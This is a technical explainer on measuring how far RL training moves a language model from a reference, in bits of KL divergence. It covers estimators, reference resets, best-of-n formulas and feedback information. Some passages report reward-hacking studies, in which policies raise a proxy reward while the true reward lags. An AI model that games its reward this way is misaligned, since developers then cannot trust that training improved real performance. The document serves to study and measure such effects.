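The pretraining loss per token also doesn't measure pressure toward a goal in the sense that matters for a proxy reward. In Wentworth's translation, optimization changes the world until a fixed code describes it briefly, whereas pretraining changes the code to fit a fixed text. Gradient descent is itself an optimizer with low loss as its goal, but its bits on Yudkowsky's measure would depend on how rarely randomly chosen parameters achieve such a low loss, which can't be determined from the loss per token.

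Loss can miss much of the progress between models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an Anthropic article that publishes the company's loss curve, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

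In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much reasoning models improve over time beyond what their base models' loss explains. For 19 models with downloadable weights, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement among the best open models. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

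The opposite mismatch may also occur. METR found that the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indices of capability. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even when the goal is to measure fit to data, losses need to be compared carefully between models. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. Suppose two models each need 900 nats to describe the same file. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0, although they predict the file equally well. Ivanov avoided this problem by normalizing the losses so they didn't depend on the tokens. Ivanov also got much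 the same results with web text, which counts against some people's suspicion that newer models do better in OpenAI's test because they train on more code.

The loss also has an unknown floor, because even a perfect predictor couldn't foresee every token. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.6 nats, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable loss. If the floor were zero, the same fall would have removed 23%, though the number of bits gained would be the same.

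### Why divergences don't add up across stages

It would be convenient to measure each stage against the one before and add the results. Unfortunately, this gives the wrong total. In the example that opened this section, the stages correspond to three coins:

| Change | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.53 bits |
| 90/10 to 99/1 | 0.10 bits |
| 50/50 to 99/1 | 0.92 bits |

The steps add up to only 0.63 bits. To see where the rest comes from, call the three distributions *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂. The likelihood ratio for the whole change is the product of the ratios for the two steps, so

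$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2 \,\|\, P_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2 \,\|\, P_1) + \mathbb{E}_{P_2}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}\right].$$

The last term is the first step's log ratio, averaged over the final model's outputs. The first step made heads more likely, and the final coin lands heads more often than the middle one, so this average is 0.82 bits, compared with 0.53 when averaged over the middle model's outputs. Adding the second step's divergence of 0.10 bits gives 0.92. The two steps' divergences add exactly only if the second step leaves the average of the first step's log ratio unchanged.

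Retracing a step produces the opposite error. Moving a coin from 50/50 to 90/10 and back gives a sum of 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits, even though the coin's final divergence from its starting distribution is zero. Similarly, if a developer trained a chatbot to be more agreeable and then fully undid the change, the sum would count both changes even though the chatbot's behavior would be the same as before.

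Small steps make the sum even less useful. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 in four steps of ten percentage points gives a total of 0.15 bits. Forty steps of one point give about 0.016 bits, because the divergence of a small step shrinks roughly with the square of its size. Saving checkpoints more often can therefore push the sum of divergences between successive checkpoints toward zero without changing the final model.

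The earlier result that bits add applies to independent feats. For example, biasing two separate coins from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence of 0.53 bits for each coin and 1.06 bits for the pair. Successive training stages act on the same outputs, so their bits need not add, because the second stage can reinforce or undo what the first one did.

### Resetting the reference during training

Developers sometimes change the reference during a reinforcement learning run. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty can become large enough to cancel most of the incentive to improve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that standard training on checkable tasks stalls in this way after a few hundred steps.

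One response is to drop the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) considers this better justified when training starts from a base model that has had no supervised fine-tuning. For models that have had it, the paper keeps the penalty but periodically resets the optimizer state and replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which returns the penalty to zero and lets training continue.

In theory, a reset is equivalent to weakening the penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, as the previous section derived. If each round uses the last round's result as its reference, this multiplication happens again and again. After *k* rounds from an original reference *Q*,

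$$P_k(x) \;\propto\; P_{k-1}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta} \;\propto\; Q(x)\, e^{k\,r(x)/\beta} \;=\; Q(x)\, e^{r(x)/(\beta/k)}.$$

After *k* rounds that each use the previous round's policy as the reference, the result is the policy that a single round would produce with β divided by *k*. Suppose heads earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is set so that one round turns a fair coin into a 90/10 coin, which multiplies the odds of heads by nine. A second round multiplies them by nine again, giving odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% heads. One round with half the penalty gives the same coin.

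The equivalence assumes that every round reaches its optimum and uses the same reward. It also shows that adding up divergences measured from each round's latest reference can greatly understate the total divergence from the original model. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the average reward by two standard deviations took 2.9 bits. The divergences of five such rounds sum to 14.4 bits, but the final model's divergence from the original is 72 bits. The square roots of the divergences add up in this case, as Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated rounds of training.

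In practice, resets and weaker penalties can produce quite different models. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two on summarizing Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model (8 billion parameters) as the true reward and trained the proxy on its judgments. They reset the reference every 200 steps.

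One test on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model compared resetting the reference, with a β of 0.3, against keeping it fixed, with a β of 0.06. In theory, the two should reach equal proxy reward after about five rounds. At 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

The pattern mostly held across model sizes. The figures below show how often the true reward favored a model's summary over the one in the dataset, with β tuned for each method:

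| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, fixed reference | Reinforcement learning, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the fixed reference lost only because its penalty was too strong early or late in the run, and resets did better both times. First, they plotted true reward against divergence from the initial model for a range of constant penalties, and none matched resets. Second, they kept the original reference but divided β by the round number, so that the theoretical optimum in each round was the same as with resets. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

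Within each round, the proxy reward rose quickly and leveled off. If training continued, the policy then settled into a flatter region, where small random changes to its parameters reduced its reward less, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own outputs. Their explanation is that resetting the reference at that point keeps the next round near a region where the proxy is fairly reliable, whereas a weak penalty toward the original model does not. This fits the measurements, although the supporting theory assumes continuous actions and language models choose discrete tokens.

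The advantage also seems to depend on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while an ordinary penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. In two repeats of the whole process with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each method won once. These runs stopped early, so the policy may not have had time to reach flatter regions, but the paper doesn't test that. The summarization results still show that two policies can be equally far from the same reference and differ in true reward.

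### Matching the reference to the question

A sensible rule is to use as the reference whatever the question takes as its starting point:

| Question | Reference |
|---|---|
| Has the policy moved beyond the replies its reward model learned from? | The model that wrote those replies |
| How much did reinforcement learning change the model? | The model at the start of that stage |
| How much did all training after pretraining change it? | The base model |
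| Did something go wrong in the last few hundred steps? | The previous checkpoint |
| Do test results for the last release still apply? | That release |
| How much better does the model predict text? | A simpler predictor, with the average taken over real text |

One model can be the right reference for several of these questions at first but not later. Before reinforcement learning begins, the fine-tuned model is usually both the starting point of the stage and the source of the reward model's training data. If developers later collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them, the reference for measuring distance from the reward model's training data should change, but the reference for measuring change since the start of the stage should stay the same. Resetting the KL penalty changes neither reference, because it doesn't retrain the reward model or change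 where the stage began.

Whoever measures optimization pressure should choose the reference distribution beforehand, since choosing it afterward would make it easy to stay under a limit. Developers who reset the reference to the current policy during training should also keep a copy of the original model, because their training software will show a divergence of zero immediately after each reset, however far the policy has moved since the run began.

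## Estimating divergence from a model's outputs

KL divergence is defined as a sum with one term for every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>2,500</sup> possible replies of 500 tokens, which is too many to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of outputs.

### Sampling and scoring replies

For a trained model, the procedure has four steps:

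1. Fix a set of prompts.
2. Have the optimized policy write one or more replies to each prompt.
3. Run both the policy and the reference over every reply, and record the probability that each model gives to each token.
4. For each token, subtract the log of the reference's probability from the log of the policy's. Add up these differences over the reply, then average the totals over all replies.

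Suppose a reply has three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5. The base-2 log ratios are 1, 0 and −0.32, so the reply contributes their sum, 0.68 bits. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, implements the whole calculation in six short lines of code. Scoring a reply under the reference takes much less time than generating one.

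The average log ratio over replies sampled from the policy converges on the KL divergence, because the definition weights each reply by how often the policy produces it. The estimate needs more replies when the log ratio varies more between them, and for similar models the log ratio varies a lot compared with its average.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to turn a sampled likelihood ratio into an estimate. Write ρ for the likelihood ratio, the policy's probability divided by the reference's. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of a single sample, as a multiple of the true divergence:

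| Estimator | Value for one sample | Bias at 0.005 nats | Spread at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Spread at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½(ln ρ)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 1/ρ − 1 + ln ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

These results are for two bell curves of equal width, with centers 0.1 standard deviations apart for the smaller divergence and 1 standard deviation apart for the larger.

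The four-step procedure averages the plain log ratio, k1. This estimator is unbiased, but when the two distributions are close, nearly half the samples give negative values that almost cancel the positive ones. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that for two similar models, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log ratio. A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore means a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is 20 times the divergence itself. Getting the standard error of k1 down to 10% of the true value takes 40,000 samples.

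The k2 estimator squares the log ratio, which makes every sample positive and removes most of the noise. It also introduces a bias that grows from negligible to substantial as the distributions become less similar.

The third estimator, k3, starts from k1 and adds 1/ρ − 1. The addition averages exactly zero over the policy's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} - 1\right] = \sum_x Q(x) - 1 = 0$$

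so it introduces no bias. It is high when k1 is low and low when k1 is high, so much of the noise cancels. The result is also never negative, because the logarithm of a number never exceeds the number minus one. At 0.005 nats, k3 needs only about 200 samples for the accuracy that takes k1 40,000.

Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2. But its advantage over k1 shrinks as the distributions move apart, and can reverse. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, measured against a fair one, the estimate from a single flip has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats under k1 and 0.67 under k3. This happens because k3 includes the term 1/ρ, which becomes very large for an output that the reference favored and the policy almost never produces.

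Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this problem with real text. They took a GPT-2 model that wrote movie reviews, trained it further to write positive ones, and drew 4,000 replies to each of 512 prompts. The divergence was 6.76 nats per reply. With one reply per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The occasional negative review produced a large value of 1/ρ because the original model was much more likely to write it. In theory k3 is also unbiased here, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability.

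k3 can be applied to whole replies, but most training software applies it to each token and adds up the results. Both methods give an unbiased estimate of the divergence per reply. The per-token method works much better because the two models usually give similar probabilities to any single token, even when their probabilities for the whole reply differ by a factor of a thousand. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) had to work with whole replies because its models don't write from left to right. In its experiments, k3 made training unstable and only k2 allowed stable learning.

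An estimator that measures divergence accurately can still be wrong as a training penalty. Training follows the penalty's gradient, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence doesn't always give an unbiased estimate of the divergence's gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems, using k1 or k3 either subtracted from the reward or placed directly in the loss. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. In the loss, k1 has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference, and training was sometimes unstable. Training with k3 in the reward collapsed. The popular algorithm GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which was stable, but at each token this follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the reference first. A GRPO training log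 can therefore contain a correct estimate of the divergence with the policy first, while the penalty acts on the divergence with the reference first.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

All three estimators use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to write. But at every position both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so software can calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Amini and colleagues add up these exact values along each sampled reply:

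$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the reply up to position *t*. The only randomness left is in which partial replies the policy reaches. The estimate is never negative, and in the movie-review experiment its standard deviation was 0.11, against 0.16 for k1.

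They also claimed a proof that this method is never noisier than k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that this isn't true in general. For example, suppose the policy starts a reply with "heads" 90% of the time and the reference does so 50% of the time, and both models stop after "heads". After "tails", the policy always adds a word that the reference would add one time in nine. The likelihood ratio is 1.8 for the "heads" reply and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the "tails" reply, so k1 gives the true divergence of 0.59 nats every time. Exact values at each position give 0.37 nats after "heads" and 2.57 after "tails", which average 0.59 only over many samples. In k1, the noise from the first token cancels a difference later in the reply. The exact calculation removes that noise but keeps the difference.

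Such cases seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues tested eight pairs of models and found that k1 was less noisy on 1.5% of 4,096 prompts, although the share was 12.3% for Tülu 3. The exact calculation reduced the variance overall for every pair, and by more when the models were closer:

| Models compared | Variance as a share of k1's |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, movie reviews | 86% |
| Tülu 3 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 32% |
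| Successive versions of Gemma 2 | 6–11% |

For successive versions, that is equivalent to drawing 9 to 17 times as many samples. They also suggest a weighted mix of the two estimates, with the weight fitted to the data. On the prompts where the exact calculation had increased the variance, the mix lowered the median variance from 13% above k1's to 3% below it.

Memory is the main practical obstacle. Storing a probability for each of 100,000 tokens at 5,000 positions takes 500 million numbers per model for one reply. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) calculates the exact sum for the *k* most likely tokens at each position and draws one random token to represent the rest, weighted so that the estimate is unbiased for any *k*. Ignoring the unlikely tokens is simpler but biased. In the paper's simulation, this simpler method had smaller gradient errors than the unbiased one when samples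 were small, but larger errors when samples were large.

An evaluator comparing many models can avoid generating new replies from each one. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) scores one shared set of prompts and replies under every model and estimates the divergence between any two models as half the variance of their log-likelihood ratios. This takes little compute, but it relies on the models being close to each other and to the source of the shared text. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, compared with a fair coin, half the variance gives 0.22 nats, while the true divergence is 0.37.

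### Which text to score

The direction of the KL divergence depends on which model generated the text. Averaging the same log ratios over the reference's replies instead of the policy's gives the KL divergence in the other direction, with a minus sign. If the policy is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and the reference is a fair coin, the average is −0.74 bits over the fair coin's flips and 0.53 bits over the policy's.

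Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Temperature is a setting that sharpens a model's token probabilities before each draw if it is below 1, and flattens them if it is above 1. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled, so the 90% coin lands heads 98.8% of the time. This leaves three possible results:

| Temperature when sampling | Temperature when scoring | Average log ratio |
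|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 bits |

The top row is the divergence of the model as trained, and the bottom row is the divergence of the model as a user would encounter it at that temperature. The middle row is easy to compute by accident, but it isn't the divergence between any two policies that someone might want to compare. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the k3 estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution being scored.

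To save time, large training runs often break this condition by generating replies with a slightly outdated copy of the policy while a newer copy is training. One can correct for this by weighting each reply by its probability under the new copy divided by its probability under the old one. Shah and colleagues note that these weights vary greatly for long replies, so most software uses cruder corrections or none. Lambert notes that the program that generates text quickly and the program that trains the model can also give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even when they run the same model.

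An agent that uses tools raises the question of which tokens to count, because its transcript mixes text that the model wrote with search results, error messages and file contents that it didn't. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for everything else. Since a search engine responds to a query in the same way whichever model sent it, the environment's part cancels:

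$$\ln \frac{P(\text{transcript})}{Q(\text{transcript})} = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{model's tokens}} \ln \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{everything before } t)}{Q(y_t \mid \text{everything before } t)}$$

Both models should have the tool outputs in their context, but the sum of log ratios should leave those tokens out. Including them can badly distort the estimate. For example, if an agent writes 300 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.02 nats and retrieves 4,000 tokens of web text, the correct total is 6 nats. If training has made the policy worse at predicting web text by 0.01 nats per token, including the retrieved text changes the total to −34 nats.

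Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and the sum normally covers both. The divergence of the answers alone can't be larger than this total, but it may be far smaller if the policy reaches the same answers through different reasoning. The four-step procedure can't measure the divergence of the answers separately, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. For questions with only a few possible answers, an easier method is to sample both models many times and compare how often each answer appears.

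### Which prompts to use

The estimate is an average over prompts, so it depends on the mix of prompts. If a policy diverges by 40 bits on coding prompts and 2 bits on everything else, a set with 10% coding prompts gives 5.8 bits and a set with 50% gives 21. Both are correct, but a developer could get either number from the same model. The prompts should match the purpose of the measurement, such as the tasks in the reward model's training data or a sample of real use. Reporting the results by type of prompt also helps, since an average of 5.8 bits describes neither group.

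Differences between prompts usually add more error to a divergence estimate than differences between replies to one prompt. With the 50% mix, divergence has a standard deviation of 19 bits across prompts, so an estimate from 100 randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of at least 1.9 bits, however many replies the policy writes to each. An evaluator who can collect 10,000 replies will generally get a more accurate estimate by using 10,000 different prompts. Repeated replies to one prompt are useful mainly for studying that prompt.

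A chatbot's prompt format includes markers around each turn of the conversation, which may differ between models. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* gives each model the format it was trained on. A base model has no such format, so anyone using one as the reference must choose how to present the prompt. A poor choice could add many bits that have little to do with training.

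### Length and averaging

Divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply, so longer replies have larger divergences even if the policy changed by the same amount at each token. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats (14 bits) over 500 tokens and 100 nats (144 bits) over 5,000. A reasoning model can therefore have ten times the divergence of an ordinary chatbot just because it writes ten times as much.

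Training can also change the length of replies. If replies grow from 500 to 1,000 tokens while the average divergence per token stays the same, the divergence per reply doubles. Reporting only the average hides this growth, while a reader who sees only the total could mistake it for a change in every choice of word. Re and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring the divergence over at most 256 tokens, which makes models easier to compare but ignores any later tokens.

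Even an average per token is ambiguous. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) averages k3 within each reply and then over replies, so every reply has equal weight. *SmartThinker* (2026) pools the tokens of all replies, so long replies count for more. Take one reply of 100 tokens with a total of 5 nats and another of 1,900 tokens with a total of 19:

| Method of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
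| Within each reply, then over replies | 0.03 nats per token |
| Over all tokens together | 0.012 nats per token |
| Total per reply | 12 nats |

Multiplying the pooled figure by the average length of 1,000 tokens gives the correct total of 12 nats, while multiplying the other per-token figure by the same length gives 30 nats. Converting a published number into bits per reply therefore requires knowing the averaging method as well as the lengths.

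### Divergence during real training runs

Training software usually logs an estimate of the divergence at every step. Lambert shows the curves from a public run that trained OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with GRPO on tasks that a program could check. The run started from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and used no KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the base model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape. The run also shows that a policy's reward can keep rising without a steady increase in its divergence from the reference.

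*GRPO-λ* (2025) plots the divergence for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. The paper's modified algorithm moved the policy further from the reference than ordinary GRPO did, but the divergence stayed fairly stable throughout training. The paper attributes this stability to a limit on how strongly training could push the policy away from low-scoring replies, without which the divergence might have grown rapidly.

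In another GRPO run, from *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), replies grew until many reached the 2,048-token limit, then became shorter and settled at a steady length. The divergence fluctuated after the replies hit the limit, then stabilized. A bump in a KL curve may come from a change in reply length, so it helps to plot the two together.

A KL curve may also be flat because a controller kept the divergence near a target. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues used this method in early work on training language models from human preferences. Their software raised the penalty's strength, β, by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds ended up with about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. In such a run, the KL curve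 mostly reflects the target the developers chose, while β shows how hard the training was pushing against that limit.

### The formula for best-of-*n*

The four-step procedure doesn't work directly for best-of-*n* because the model provides the probability of writing a reply, but not the probability that the reply will be written and then beat *n* − 1 others. Researchers usually use a formula instead, which takes a few lines to derive.

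Replace each reply's proxy reward with its rank *u*, the share of the reference's replies that score no higher. If no two replies tie and each is individually very unlikely, the ranks of ordinary replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws has a rank below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u<sup>n</sup>*. The density of the best rank is therefore *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, the starting point that Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, also use. Since the density of ordinary ranks is 1, this is also the likelihood ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

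$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals −1/*n*. For large *n* this is about ln *n* − 1, which is how the best of 60,000 replies in the experiment by Gao and colleagues came to about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best of *n* draws is the worse answer only if every draw is, which has probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. As *n* grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the better answer, and that policy is one bit from the reference. The true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit:

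| *n* | True divergence | Formula | Estimator from Beirami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 4 | 0.66 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 16 | 1.00 bits | 2.65 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.00 bits | 8.52 bits | 1.00 bits |

The formula fails when the same reply is likely to appear more than once among the *n* draws. If no reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. For 16 draws and replies with probabilities below one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is fine for essays and long summaries. Beirami and colleagues found it much less accurate for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", for which Gemma 9B, the model they tested, had few likely replies. The formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

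Their estimator corrects for this using ε, the reference's probability of the reply that won:

$$\hat{D} = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The estimate is the average of this quantity over the winners of many best-of-*n* runs. If ε is tiny, the quantity is close to the standard formula. If a reply is so likely that *n* draws will almost certainly include it, the quantity is close to ln(1/ε), the divergence from always giving that reply. The estimate never exceeds the standard formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it never falls below the true divergence. They haven't proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

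The estimator can be noisy when the best reply is rare. In one of their examples, the best of five possible replies has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As the number of draws, *n*, grows, the true divergence levels off near 2 bits, then climbs toward 13.3 bits once *n* is large enough for the best reply to turn up. At 1,000 draws, the true divergence is 2.6 bits, while the formula gives 8.5. About one run in ten with that many draws includes the best reply, and those few runs have a large effect on the average.

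Neither the formula nor the estimator accounts for tied rewards, which are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a math problem pass, and the software picks at random among those that do. Every solution may be a unique text with a tiny probability, so ε does not reveal the problem, and both methods return 2.65 bits for 16 draws. But selection has only raised the share of passing solutions from 50% to nearly 100%, which takes one bit. The calculation should use the probability of passing instead of the probability of the text.

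A related method draws replies until one reaches a set reward. If each reply has probability *w* of reaching it, the divergence is ln(1/*w*), the same as for a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction *w*. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate this divergence without knowing *w* or any of the model's probabilities. If the *M*th reply is the first to succeed, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*M* − 1) is an unbiased estimate in nats. Success on the sixteenth try gives an estimate of 3.32 nats, or 4.8 bits.

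For the best of 16, the divergence is at most 2.65 bits, while the rank measure averages 4.88 bits, or 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16 nats. About 1.44 bits of the difference is the rank measure's average score for a single unselected draw. The remaining 0.79 bits arise because best-of-*n* has no sharp cutoff in rank and sometimes returns a mediocre reply. Without further detail, "bits of optimization" could refer to either number.

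### Signs of a bad estimate

A clearly negative average is the most obvious sign of a mistake, since the true divergence can't be below zero. By chance, k1 can average slightly below zero when the models are close. But if the average is several standard errors below zero, the software probably scored text that the policy didn't generate, or used different settings for sampling and scoring. Neither k3 nor the exact per-token calculation can be negative, so they hide these mistakes. Computing k1 is a useful check even when the published figure comes from another estimator.

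Comparing k1 with k3 on whole replies can show that the k3 estimate is unreliable. The k3 estimate minus the k1 estimate equals the average of 1/ρ minus one, which should be close to zero. In the movie-review experiment, k3 was 0.48 nats lower than k1, so 1/ρ averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. This gap suggests that the sample contains too few of the rare replies on which k3 depends, or that the software handled them badly. In either case, the k3 figure is unreliable, and a larger sample may change it abruptly.

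The estimated divergence of a policy from itself should be zero. If the probabilities recorded during generation differ from those the scoring software calculates for the same model and text, the difference shows how much of a small divergence could come from the software alone.

Rounding is a particular problem for nearly identical models, such as two checkpoints a few steps apart. BF16, a compact number format common in AI training, stores values between 4 and 8 in steps of 0.031. Rounding can therefore change the difference between two log probabilities in that range by more than the 0.02 nats per token being measured. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that errors also occur in the more precise 32-bit format, where two slightly different log probabilities can round to the same number and give a divergence of exactly zero. Rounding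 can affect even exact per-token sums, because large positive and negative terms have to cancel almost perfectly.

A divergence estimate of exactly zero is therefore suspicious when the models are known to differ. An estimate that only halves when the difference between the models' raw scores halves is also suspicious, since for small differences it should fall to about a quarter. Amos recommends subtracting the raw scores before converting them to probabilities, and calculating k3 from a series when the log ratio is small. These fixes are only for similar models, because some overflow when the models are far apart. They also can't recover a difference that rounding has already removed from the raw scores.

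For best-of-*n*, a divergence estimate is suspect if it keeps rising with *n* on questions that have only a few possible answers. If the best answer has a probability of one in eight under the reference policy, selection can move the policy at most 3 bits from that reference, so a larger figure must have come from the formula.

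## Checking divergence against the information that feedback supplies

A developer who trains a model on 10,000 pass/fail scores gives it at most 10,000 bits of information about which answers are good. If training could never produce more bits of optimization than the feedback supplied, counting scores would be an easy way to check a divergence estimate. Unfortunately, researchers use "bits" for three different quantities here:

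- Information received is how much the feedback reveals about the reward.
- Information stored is the length of the shortest file that records the change to the model's parameters.
- Divergence is how far the model's outputs have moved from the reference.

A single run could receive 10,000 bits of feedback, need a file of three million bits, and diverge from its starting point by 14 bits per reply, and these figures would not contradict each other.

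### Information per training episode

An episode in reinforcement learning is one complete attempt at a task. If a program marks the attempt as a pass or a fail, and the policy passes with probability *p*, the mark carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

A pass/fail result supplies one bit when the policy passes half the time, 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred, and zero when it always fails. So 10,000 attempts at a task with a one-in-a-hundred pass rate may supply only about 800 bits. In supervised training, every token of the example text supplies some information, typically around one bit.

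Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) uses this difference to predict how small an update reinforcement learning needs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter changes each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. At rank 1, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Schulman trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. Earlier work suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so even this adapter had room for almost 19 times as much. It reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model, within the noise in the results. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million episodes.

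The argument can be made precise using mutual information, written *I*, which is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The update from one attempt is *G* = *S* × *A*. Here *S* is the change in parameters that would make the attempt more likely, and *A*, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than average. Let *R* be the reward function, which the training algorithm doesn't know. Given the training history,

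$$I(G; R) \;\le\; I(S, A; R) \;=\; I(A; R \mid S) \;\le\; H(A).$$

The first step holds because nothing calculated from *S* and *A* can contain more information about *R* than *S* and *A* do. The second holds because the model wrote the attempt before anyone scored it, so *S* alone provides no new information about *R*. The last holds because a quantity can't convey more information than its entropy. The update may consist of billions of numbers, but nearly all of their detail describes the attempt, not the reward. In practice, the advantage also depends on the other attempts at the same problem, but 32 pass/fail marks still supply at most 32 bits in total.

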